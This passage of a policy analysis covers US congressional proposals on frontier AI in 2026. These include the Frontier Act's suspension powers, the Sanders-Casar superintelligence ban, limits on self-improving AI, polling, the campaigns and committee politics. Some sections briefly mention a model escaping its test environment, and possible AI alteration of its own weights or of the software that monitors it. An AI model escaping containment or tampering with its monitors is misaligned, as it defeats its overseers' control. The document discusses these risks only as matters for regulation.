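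A company is also covered only if it offers the technology to outsiders and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. An unreleased model earns nothing, so the department might have no power over the newest systems unless it read "technology" to mean a company's whole line of models or changed the definition by rule.

### Suspending work inside a company

The Frontier Act would cover unreleased models. Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wrote it and first published it as a 269-page draft on 4 June. That draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the draft, according to King's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. The sponsors dropped much of it and introduced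 the rest on 23 July, joined by two more Democrats and two more Republicans.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and puts heavier duties on those with more money. The largest developers, probably about five companies, would have to hire private verification organizations, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether their precautions are adequate. Under the bill, precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A ban would instead outlaw superintelligence regardless of its promised benefits.

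Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding in writing that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A provisional order would need only a preliminary finding and would last 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. Fines would run up to $10 million per violation per day, and willful violations would be crimes.

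A catastrophic risk means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post from the Canary Institute, interprets any model's escape from its test environment as a loss of control, which the developer would have to report within 72 hours. On that reading, the government would have heard about the July break-in quickly. But the Secretary could have suspended the models only after finding that a disaster above the statutory thresholds was present or impending.

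A willing Secretary could use successive orders to keep one model shut down for years. Stopping companies from pursuing superintelligence in general would be much harder, because each order needs a finding about a particular model, and a training run that might produce superintelligence in two years poses no imminent risk yet.

Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The White House had already clamped down on models from OpenAI and Anthropic by July, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Under Section 8, a future President who feared an imminent catastrophe could not improvise such restrictions. Congress could still pass a ban later, since a new statute can replace an old one.

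The office that would implement the bill looks weak. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules, but *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* criticizes the bill for providing no money and no power to subpoena documents. The Secretary alone would choose this official, whereas the President nominates and the Senate confirms all the other Under Secretaries of Commerce, according to *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*. The June draft had authorized $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that already tests advanced models, but the July bill does not mention the center.

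King, a researcher at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, still considers the bill the strongest Congress has produced, because lawmakers could later update it without dismantling the verification system. He criticizes a clause that lets the Under Secretary raise the 10²⁶ threshold but never lower it, even if more efficient training produces dangerous models that fall below it. This is a serious flaw for anyone who hopes to use the Frontier Act as the basis for a ban.

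### Agents, data centers and newer drafts

The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Democrat Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey and Republican Mike Lawler of New York, would set safeguards for AI agents but would not let the government stop any model. Agents are systems that take actions on a computer network with little supervision. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would publish guidance on how organizations can find the agents on their networks, check who built them and revoke their access. Federal agencies and contractors would have to build those safeguards into the agents they buy and use, according to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026). The guidance would be voluntary for everyone else, as Common Dreams, a progressive news site, noted when comparing the bill with the Sanders-Casar ban.

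Gottheimer's office says the bill was introduced on 9 September, although Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) gave 3 September as the expected date. An endorsement in the office's release calls the bill the AI Agent Standardization and Security Act, which may be an earlier title and describes the bill more accurately than the current one.

The moratorium bill from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York is much broader. It covers upgrades to AI data centers as well as new ones, so companies could not easily get around it by putting better chips in existing buildings. It would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable policies.

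The moratorium would last until Congress passed a law that "expressly terminates" it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. That law would have to provide for federal approval of AI products before release, among other conditions on jobs, energy costs and the environment. AI companies can now get what they want if Congress does nothing. Under the moratorium, they would lose more each month that Congress failed to act, giving them a strong reason to help write the law that ended it.

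That pressure also helps explain why the bill has so little chance. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, warned that a moratorium would eliminate hundreds of thousands of jobs, and Noor's *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* judged the bill highly unlikely to pass the Senate. The article also reported that towns and counties in several states had passed temporary bans and that at least 11 states were considering something similar. Most support for these pauses comes from concern about electricity bills, water and pollution, so it may not carry over to a ban on superintelligence, which would still allow many data centers.

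A lesser-known proposal, H.R. 9914 and its Senate counterpart S. 5105, would let AI companies decide whether to stop. Competitors that agree to hold back a product risk breaking antitrust law. The bill would exempt agreements to delay or limit the deployment of high-risk AI models, provided the companies give written notice first. It has sponsors from both parties in both chambers. Companies that say they would slow down if their rivals did could no longer cite antitrust law as a reason not to seek such an agreement.

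More bills are being prepared. A July draft from Sen. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board and define frontier models by their performance at dangerous tasks, with no threshold for computing power (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). On 19 November, House members Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of an AI safety bill, which *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes as broad.

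### Forbidding AI that improves itself

A ban on recursive self-improvement would come closer to a ban on superintelligence than anything else on this list, because many researchers expect superintelligence to come from AI systems that do AI research. Casar and Van Hollen proposed quite different versions in November. Casar's would draw on the precursor clause in his September bill, which probably covers models that companies use today. Van Hollen's would allow a company to automate nearly all of its research, as long as people kept a reliable way to turn the system off.

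Either version has to specify how much human involvement makes research lawful. A law could require a named person to approve every training run. Inspectors could easily check for these approvals, but that person could approve every run without reviewing it. Alternatively, a law could list steps that no model may take unsupervised, such as starting a training run, changing its own weights or altering the software that monitors it. This would still allow ordinary coding assistants while restricting the steps most likely to lead to a loss of control. However, inspectors would need the companies' internal records to enforce it.

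Some of the narrower bills would help supply that information. The plan under S. 2938 would have to include an analysis of what testers learn about "automated AI development capabilities," and the Frontier Act would require large developers to report catastrophic risks from models they use only internally.

### Would a narrower law help a ban or replace it?

Groups that want to prohibit superintelligence have generally also supported narrower bills. ControlAI, which campaigns for a prohibition, endorsed the Kill Switch Act, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The Future of Life Institute, which organized a public call for a prohibition in 2025, signed a letter to Senate leaders that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published on 16 September. The letter called for binding federal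 standards and compulsory independent audits as a minimum, and did not mention a ban.

The practical case for passing narrower bills first is that the government could not enforce a ban today. No federal agency can routinely compel developers to disclose what happens during a training run. Testers under S. 2938 would learn which measurements predict dangerous abilities, and a later bill could use those measurements instead of phrases like "could lead to." The shutdown systems that companies built to comply with the Kill Switch Act would work equally well under a ban. The political case is that members who have voted to let the Commerce Department suspend one model have accepted that the government may halt AI development, so the remaining argument is about how much of it to halt.

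A narrower law could instead satisfy the demand for action. Members could tell voters that they had dealt with AI, and companies could cite a favorable federal test or a clean audit as evidence that their work was safe. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, promoted the Kill Switch Act with the line "Brakes are the reason cars go fast." That is a good argument for the bill, but it presents the shutdown power as a way to let the industry keep moving. OpenAI and Anthropic have endorsed the idea of a government mechanism to slow AI development, according to a Washington Post report that Common Dreams quoted. They may well mean it, but if the alternative is a ban, they also have an obvious interest in a mechanism that the government might never use.

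A testing law would also give hesitant members a reason to wait. For the first 360 days they could say that the experts had not reported yet, and after that they could ask for another year of data.

The Frontier Act carries the greatest risk of replacing a ban rather than leading to one. It would prevent states from adding their own rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. A state might still be able to ban superintelligence, but it would have trouble getting the information to enforce the ban. Because the federal office in charge would be unfunded, Congress could create the appearance of oversight with little expertise behind it. S. 2938 carries less of this risk because it leaves state law alone and requires the Secretary to bring the subject back to Congress every year.

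Narrower laws seem more likely to help a ban than to prevent one. The demand for a ban in 2026 grew mainly out of the July break-in and similar incidents. Another serious incident would revive that demand even with a testing law on the books, and reporting duties would make such incidents harder to hide. If Trump would veto a ban, a testing law passed in 2027 would do little to hurt a ban's chances before his term ends in 2029. The risk would be greater if a ban came within a few votes of enactment, because a moderate alternative could then draw away the last members it needed. For now, supporters of a ban have more reason to fight over particular clauses than to oppose narrower bills outright. In the Frontier Act, they would want a budget for the new office, a computing threshold that can be lowered as well as raised, and no clause making Section 8 the only emergency power.

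## Finding supporters in both parties

Both the Sanders-Casar ban and the narrower bills would need Republican votes in the Senate, where the Democratic caucus will be four votes short of the 60 that most bills require. Many Republicans distrust the large AI companies, and several have written bills with Democrats to restrain them. But a ban on superintelligence goes much further, and the best-known conservatives who support one are outside Congress.

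### What populists on the left and right want

Populists in both parties complain that a few rich companies are making decisions about AI that affect everyone else. When Sanders released the text of the ban, he told reporters it was "fairly insane" that the industry did not know where AI might go next, as Roll Call reported. Steve Bannon, who advised Trump in the White House in 2017 and now hosts the *War Room* podcast, told his listeners in 2025 that opening a nail salon on Capitol Hill involves more restrictions than building AI.

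They also agree that companies should not judge the safety of their own products. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders in September 2026 that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (quoted in Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Casar similarly objected to voluntary commitments that depend on a company's own tolerance for risk, saying that this "is not how this works in any other industry."

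Hawley thinks AI companies threaten human dignity as well as wages. Many religious conservatives agree, but Sanders rarely raises the objection about dignity. At a conservative conference in September 2025, Hawley said that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist." Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, and Hawley sees their ideas behind much of the AI industry.

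The two sides differ most over remedies. Sanders wants the public to own part of the industry. In June 2026 he introduced a bill to create a sovereign wealth fund, paid for by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, according to the Associated Press' *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Hawley relies more on courts and on rules for particular products. In 2025 he and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, proposed letting people sue AI developers as they would sue the maker of a defective appliance. He and Blumenthal proposed banning companies from offering AI companions to minors.

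Hawley is willing to outlaw an AI product, at least when the victims are children. A Republican may find it harder to accept the new Cabinet department and federal charters in the Sanders-Casar bill, because someone who distrusts Google may also distrust a large federal agency. S. 2938 places its testing program in the existing Department of Energy, and a ban written for Republican votes would probably also rely on an existing agency.

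Distrust of companies does not always extend to the technology. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, sorts the people shaping AI politics into six groups and writes that left-leaning "AI populists" believe the problem is who controls AI. Public ownership or stricter antitrust enforcement could satisfy someone with that view, even if a publicly owned laboratory went on to build superintelligence.

### The 2025 fight over state AI laws

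Congress had already tested this distrust in 2025. That May, House Republicans added a provision to Trump's tax and spending bill that would have stopped states and localities from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. The House passed the bill 215 to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for it, said afterward that she had not known about the AI provision and would have voted no if she had.

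Senate Republicans planned to pass the bill by reconciliation, which takes only a simple majority. The Byrd Rule excludes provisions without a real budget effect from such bills, and an order to the states to stop regulating AI has none. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore made compliance a condition of federal funding. His first version would have denied states their share of a $42 billion broadband program if they regulated AI. After the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, asked for changes, Cruz limited the condition to $500 million in new broadband funding. A state could then keep its AI laws by turning down the new money. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the wording still put the $42 billion at risk.

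The opposition came from both parties and from outside Washington. Forty state attorneys general wrote to Congress against the House version, and 17 Republican governors wrote against the Senate's. Bannon campaigned against it on his show, and Hawley offered to help Democrats remove it. Child-safety groups feared it would block state laws on chatbots and social media.

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had a local reason to object, since her state protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. On 29 June she agreed to a compromise with Cruz that would have shortened the period to five years and exempted laws protecting children and performers, if those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Critics pointed out that almost any effective law might fail that test. Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day, saying it could let technology companies "exploit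 kids, creators, and conservatives," and joined Cantwell in an amendment to strike the whole provision. Early on 1 July the Senate adopted the amendment by 99 to 1. Cruz voted to strike his own provision, and only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted against the amendment.

The vote shows that Republican senators will oppose something the AI industry badly wants when governors, parents' groups and populist broadcasters all ask them to. But the 99 votes overstate how many senators distrusted the industry. The compromise had already collapsed, so senators who liked the provision had little reason to support it publicly.

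The vote is also weak evidence of support for a ban, because the Senate was deciding who may regulate AI, not whether anyone may build it. A senator who voted to strike the provision to protect states' rights might well oppose a new federal department with power over a whole industry. The coalition was defending laws that states had already passed and money they expected to receive. A ban on superintelligence would protect people from something that hasn't happened yet, so governors have less reason to lobby for it.

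Trump later tried to restrict state AI laws by executive order. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* described this as a challenge to the will of voters "across blue and red states." The Democratic victory in November then upended Republican plans to override those laws in Congress, according to *Democrats win Congress* (Rijo, 2026). As that threat recedes, populists in both parties will face the harder task of agreeing on a bill to support rather than one to oppose.

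### The Statement on Superintelligence and the Pro-Human Assembly

The most prominent cross-party agreement on a ban is the short Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published on 22 October 2025. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in."

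Those conditions make it a pause under the usual definition, though a very demanding one. The statement does not name anyone to decide when scientists agree or how much public support is enough. It also describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, a much higher threshold than the Sanders-Casar bill's. A Republican could therefore sign the statement and vote against the bill without contradiction.

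The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, and Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple. Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, signed alongside Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. More than 100,000 people have since signed. The signers hold a wide range of views, but the best-known American political figures among them are former officials and broadcasters, who can't vote in Congress.

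Bannon and Sanders both appeared at the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference on AI legislation in Washington, on 15 September 2026. They wanted to persuade Congress to act faster to curb AI's effects, according to *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (Javaid, 2026). *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground* (Barrett, 2026) reported that both consider unchecked AI dangerous and Washington too slow to respond. The next day, Sanders and a group of AI experts briefed senators at the Capitol.

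*What did a progressive and a MAGA warrior make of Bernie* (Crilly, 2026) called the unusual pairing a "love-in." Its value to supporters of a ban depends mostly on Bannon's audience. A Republican member who fears a primary challenge gains some protection if a broadcaster popular with Trump's supporters favors strict limits on AI. But the two men publicly agreed about the danger and the need to act quickly, and they could easily still disagree about a bill. The day before the conference, Trump had dismissed warnings of an AI takeover as a hoax.

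### What polls show about a ban

Americans want the government to do more about AI, but polls differ widely on how much more. A six-day Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 5 October 2026 found that 80% of Democratic and 61% of Republican registered voters supported stricter regulation, according to 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of the results. The poll also found that 62% worried that AI might escape control and endanger humanity's future. These figures don't measure support for a ban, and a voter who wants stricter rules might be satisfied with compulsory testing.

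The party gap was wider on limiting data center construction, which 69% of Democrats, 55% of independents and 43% of Republicans supported. Of all registered voters, 57% thought the Trump administration was not taking AI's risks seriously enough, but only a third of Republicans agreed. A Republican in Congress can therefore support new AI rules with the backing of most Republican voters, but would have less of their support if the vote looked like a judgment on Trump.

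Majorities also oppose building superintelligence when pollsters ask about it directly. The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults in the weeks before it published its statement, and 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. That figure should not count as support for the Sanders-Casar bill, because it combines people who want a pause with people who want a permanent ban, and the institute campaigns for a prohibition. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes another study, a year later, in which more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent systems.

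In polls about AI in general, the public sounds more cautious about stopping it. The headline finding of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a September 2026 poll, was that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, more than half of respondents said a slowdown would be good, according to International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026).

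These results are compatible if people want better chatbots and medical tools but do not want machines that surpass them at everything. That would help a ban limited to superintelligence. The Sanders-Casar bill goes much further, so its opponents could fairly say that it stops much of present-day AI. Supporters would cite the polls on superintelligence and opponents would cite the CBS poll. Voters' views would depend heavily on which description of the bill they heard first.

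The public also fears other dangers more. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of respondents were concerned about a threat to human survival, but Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said Americans were "much more worried about AI being used by people to do harm to others." In the October Reuters poll, 84% of voters considered AI a threat to American workers, a larger share than for illegal immigration or competition from foreign workers. Companies could replace many workers with systems that fall well short of superintelligence, so a ban would leave much of that threat in place.

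Measures closer to the narrower bills have much broader support. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. About 8 in 10 adults considered it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), but they had little confidence in either party to manage the technology. Because voters do not yet firmly associate the issue with one party, members have some freedom to choose a policy.

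### Where members of Congress stand

Neither chamber has voted on a ban, so the only evidence of members' positions is the bills they sponsor and their public statements. Most members have neither sponsored a bill on superintelligence nor spoken publicly about it. The table lists the strongest measure that each of the better-known participants has clearly backed.

| Strongest measure backed | Democrats and allied independents | Republicans |
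|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | Sanders, Casar | No known sponsor |
| Ban on some forms of self-improving AI | Van Hollen | No known sponsor |
| Pause | Slotkin; Ocasio-Cortez, for data center construction | No known sponsor |
| Compulsory testing, audits or shutdown powers | Blumenthal, Trahan, Lieu | Hawley, Obernolte, Moran |
| Safeguards for AI agents in government use | Gottheimer | Lawler |
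| Opposition to strict new limits | None among those listed | Johnson, Cruz |

Among the Republicans, Hawley comes closest to supporting a ban, because the plans required by his bill, S. 2938, could include ways to prevent superintelligence. Moran and Obernolte are further away, since both have written bills that assume companies will keep building more capable models. Hawley's willingness to restrict AI is not typical of his party. Mike Johnson of Louisiana, the Republican speaker of the House until January, said in September that Congress should "not smother American innovation."

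Republicans who distrust AI companies have mostly supported testing, liability and protections for children rather than a ban. Those measures address complaints that constituents already have, and a member can vote for them without accepting that superintelligence is possible. Supporting a ban also puts a Republican in direct conflict with Trump, who talks about superintelligence as a race that the United States must win.

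Democrats are divided as well. Progressives have united around moratoriums and worker protections, while business-friendly members would rather pace advanced AI development than ban it, according to the newsletter article *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026). Other Democrats want to start with measures that already have wide agreement, including disclosure rules that California and New York have adopted. Some incoming members have no settled view. One party insider told the newsletter that there is no plan, only factions fighting one another.

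Support for a pause may grow as the 2028 presidential race begins. *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (Beeton, 2026) reviews the positions of possible candidates, including Elissa Slotkin, the Michigan senator who has called for a pause. Other possible candidates have chosen regulation. Maryland governor Wes Moore announced a plan in September to regulate AI, and California governor Gavin Newsom ordered faster implementation of a state law on independent oversight of AI companies. Both acted within days of the Sanders-Casar bill's release, and neither proposed a federal ban in those measures. This suggests that ambitious Democrats see more advantage in looking serious about AI than in trying to outdo Sanders.

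### Who endorsed the bill and who held back

Some people who work at AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and "we shouldn't be playing such games." Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, considered an existential catastrophe the most likely result of the current path and said a ban would be a positive change for the foreseeable future. Scholz said he was not speaking for his employer.

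Such statements make it harder to dismiss the bill as the work of people who don't understand AI. But they don't show that many employees agree, and the companies have not endorsed the bill.

When Sanders and Casar released their bill, Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, declined to support it. He said they deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously but that "a more measured approach is necessary to get this right." In early September he had argued for an enforceable deal between Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping to "end the reckless competition" in AI. Steinhauser is a longtime Republican strategist, so his refusal suggests that at least some conservatives who already accept the danger object to the bill's remedy.

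Some allies on the left also responded with other proposals. Ro Khanna, a progressive California Democrat, called the same day for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards." A week earlier, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its co-signers had asked Senate leaders for binding standards and audits. They could all support a ban later, but for now their proposals give undecided members respectable ways to act on AI without voting for one.

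A redraft with a narrower precursor clause and no new department might win some of them over. Sponsors would have to decide how much they could give up before the bill became another version of the Frontier Act.

### AI in the 2026 campaigns

AI became a familiar campaign subject in 2026 but was not the main reason most people voted. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) called it a newly prominent issue and noted that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI seemed to have decided votes only in some local races and ballot measures. But The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed the Democratic victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology.

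Polls help explain the disagreement. Fewer than 0.5% of respondents named AI or data centers as the most important issue for their vote when a New York Times/Siena poll let them answer in their own words, and 3% chose AI as the country's most important problem in a Reuters/Ipsos poll (both figures from Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Was this the AI election?*). Yet 56% of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Gage. People can agree that something mattered when a pollster mentions it, even if they would not have thought of it themselves.

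Small groups of committed voters can influence Congress, as they have on gun policy and abortion. Brad Carson, who leads Public First, a network of political groups that favors AI safety rules, described politics as "stitching together intense voters." His argument would apply to a ban if enough people chose candidates based on superintelligence alone, but the 2026 campaigns gave voters few chances to do so.

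Most campaign ads were about more immediate concerns than superintelligence, though an unusual one in Montana featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) cites a count of more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races in which Democrats ran ads against technology companies or data centers. House Democrats' campaign committee focused its attacks on Republicans who had backed tax breaks for data center developers. A Trump-backed group also attacked Democrats over their ties to data centers, so candidates in both parties evidently thought the subject could hurt an opponent.

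Voters opposed the AI industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centers across ten states. These votes are the election's best evidence of anger at the industry, because people were voting on a specific policy rather than a candidate with other positions. But, as with the earlier local pauses on construction, that anger may not carry over to superintelligence.

AI companies and their critics both spent heavily. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict AI regulation, started with more than $100 million from investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Gage reports that Leading the Future's network entered three competitive general-election races and lost all of them. Groups on the industry's side spent $27.9 million, while safety and populist groups spent $44.4 million.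 The two populist groups together opposed ten candidates, all of whom lost.

Those results should make members of Congress less afraid of the industry's money. They are weaker evidence that voters punished candidates over AI, because most of the defeated candidates were Republicans in a very good year for Democrats. One exception was Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat who lost after a populist group opposed him. The national swing toward Democrats does not explain his defeat, but one race is weak evidence.

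The safety groups' success does not amount to support for a ban. The Public First network wants binding rules for advanced AI and backs candidates in both parties, but one of its nonprofits received $40 million from Anthropic, whose frontier models the Sanders-Casar bill would pause. The Democrats it backed won, but most of the Republicans lost. Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska was the main exception. The election therefore strengthened the party more inclined to regulate AI but removed some of the Republicans who might have helped a bill reach 60 votes.

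Hashim expects Congress to pass a bill stronger than the Frontier Act within the first few months of 2027, one that requires testing and approval of the most powerful models. He also thinks strict liability for developers or data center moratoriums might now be possible, but he did not mention a ban on superintelligence. Two days later, Irwin and colleagues listed such bans among the ideas that might now get serious consideration, along with developer liability and limits on data centers.

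## Getting the bill through committee

A committee normally has to approve a ban before the full House or Senate can vote on it. The Sanders-Casar bill would be harder to get through committee because it creates a department, sets prison terms and directs diplomacy as well as regulating AI companies, and different committees handle those subjects.

### Which committees would claim a ban

In the Senate, a new bill normally goes to the single committee responsible for its main subject. The presiding officer makes the referral, but in practice the parliamentarian chooses the committee. Referral to two committees is uncommon and requires unanimous consent or a joint motion by the two party leaders.

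The House splits bills among committees more freely than the Senate does. The Speaker, also on a parliamentarian's advice, refers a bill to every committee with jurisdiction over any part of it. The Speaker names one of them the primary committee and can set deadlines for the others.

The table lists the committees with the strongest claims to jurisdiction over a ban like the Sanders-Casar bill, and the Democrat most likely to chair each one from January, judging by seniority or current position.

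| What the bill does | Senate committee | House committee |
|---|---|---|
| Regulates AI companies | Commerce (Maria Cantwell) | Energy and Commerce (Frank Pallone) |
| Restricts research | Commerce (Cantwell) | Science (Zoe Lofgren) |
| Creates a department | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs (Maggie Hassan) | Oversight (Robert Garcia) |
| Sets prison terms | Judiciary (Sheldon Whitehouse) | Judiciary (Jamie Raskin) |
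| Directs diplomacy | Foreign Relations (Chris Coons) | Foreign Affairs (Gregory Meeks) |

The Senate names are less certain than the House ones because Gary Peters, Dick Durbin and Jeanne Shaheen, the senior Democrats on the last three Senate committees, all retire in January. A senator in line to lead two committees also has to pick one.

The bill would probably go to only one of the four Senate committees, most likely Commerce. If the parliamentarian decided that the new department was the main subject, the bill would go to Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs instead. That might suit its supporters, because Hawley, Blumenthal and Slotkin all sit on that committee in the current Congress and already believe that advanced AI is dangerous.

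In the House, the bill could go to all five committees. Even after the primary committee approved it, the others would have to act, give up their claims or run out of time. Chairs often waive a claim in return for a letter saying they keep jurisdiction over the subject, but a chair who wants changes can hold out for them. The Judiciary Committee might insist on removing criminal penalties for reckless violations, and Oversight might object to the cost of a new department. Each demand takes time, and a sponsor who accepts all of them may end up with a bill much like the narrower ones already in Congress.

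No House committee has clear jurisdiction over AI safety. The AI Kill Switch Act and the Frontier Act went to entirely different committees. *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026) relayed a New York Times report that jurisdictional disputes were slowing AI legislation in general.

Party leaders can end battles over committee jurisdiction when they want a bill badly enough. In June 2002 the House set up a temporary select committee of nine members to handle the bill that created the Department of Homeland Security. Twelve standing committees had about three weeks to send it their recommendations. The House passed the bill in July, and President George W. Bush signed it in November. But Bush had asked for the department, and the House voted less than a year after the attacks of September 11.

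A bill's text determines which committees it goes to, so sponsors can also avoid some committees' claims to jurisdiction by leaving provisions out. Casar's "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, with civil fines and an existing agency to enforce them, might involve only two House committees.

### How S. 2938 stopped in Senate Commerce

The Hawley-Blumenthal evaluation bill avoided the problem of competing claims but still stalled in committee. According to the U.S. Senate's record, the Senate referred it to Commerce on 29 September 2025, the day Hawley introduced it, even though the bill would place its testing program in the Department of Energy. Almost a year later, the committee had not sent the bill to the floor, and Solender reported that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on it.

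Neither sponsor sits on the Commerce Committee, so they could not offer the bill there as an amendment to another bill. The chair, Ted Cruz, also had different priorities. In the same month that Hawley introduced S. 2938, Cruz introduced a bill to let AI companies apply for temporary waivers from federal regulations.

Supporters of a ban can learn from S. 2938, which did not get through a committee whose chair wanted a different approach, even though it had a sponsor from each party and would not stop anyone from building anything.

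### What a chair can do

A chair decides when the committee meets and what is on the agenda. The chair also hires most of the staff, picks most of the witnesses at hearings, and usually chooses the text that members amend at a markup. The majority party has more seats, so a chair who keeps the party's members together can get a bill approved without any votes from the other party.

A hearing commits the chair to very little because it ends without a vote, though it can draw news coverage and produce testimony that supports a later bill. In a markup, every committee member has to take a position, so chairs tend to schedule one only when they expect to win.

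Cruz used this power in the summer of 2026 and didn't need any other senator's agreement. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that he canceled a markup of AI legislation due before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety bills.

In both chambers, a majority of a committee can call a meeting on a particular bill if the chair refuses to. Members very rarely do this, because they depend on the chair to take up their own bills.

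Even a cooperative chair cannot guarantee a vote by the full chamber. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Speaker Mike Johnson had signaled that the House would not act on AI before the election.

### The talks between Cruz and Klobuchar

The most serious attempt at an AI safety law in 2026 took place in private. Cruz negotiated with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reports that they were discussing a bill with three main parts. Developers of the most advanced models would be legally required to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model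 it judged unsafe, though the company could challenge the decision in federal court. States could no longer enforce their own laws on some of the same risks.

The negotiators had different aims. Cruz described the bill as a response to "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats," which would leave out many of the incidents that had alarmed Congress that summer. Klobuchar wanted to require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Commerce, was not leading the talks but set out her own terms in public. She wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test the most powerful models, and the tests to cover cyberattacks as well as weapons.

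The talks went from promising to stuck in less than three weeks. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go and reported that Cantwell had raised her concerns on X. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and both Cruz and Klobuchar said the committee would not act before the election. "I'm frustrated by that," Cruz said in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), adding that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress.

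The immediate obstacle was that the two parties could not agree on who would run the tests and how much power the government would have. Time was also short, since the Senate expected to be in Washington for only three more weeks before the election and the House for one. Democrats also had less and less reason to settle. Polls favored them, and Cantwell stood to become chair in January, so compromising in September would have meant giving up state laws for a weaker bill than they might soon be able to write themselves.

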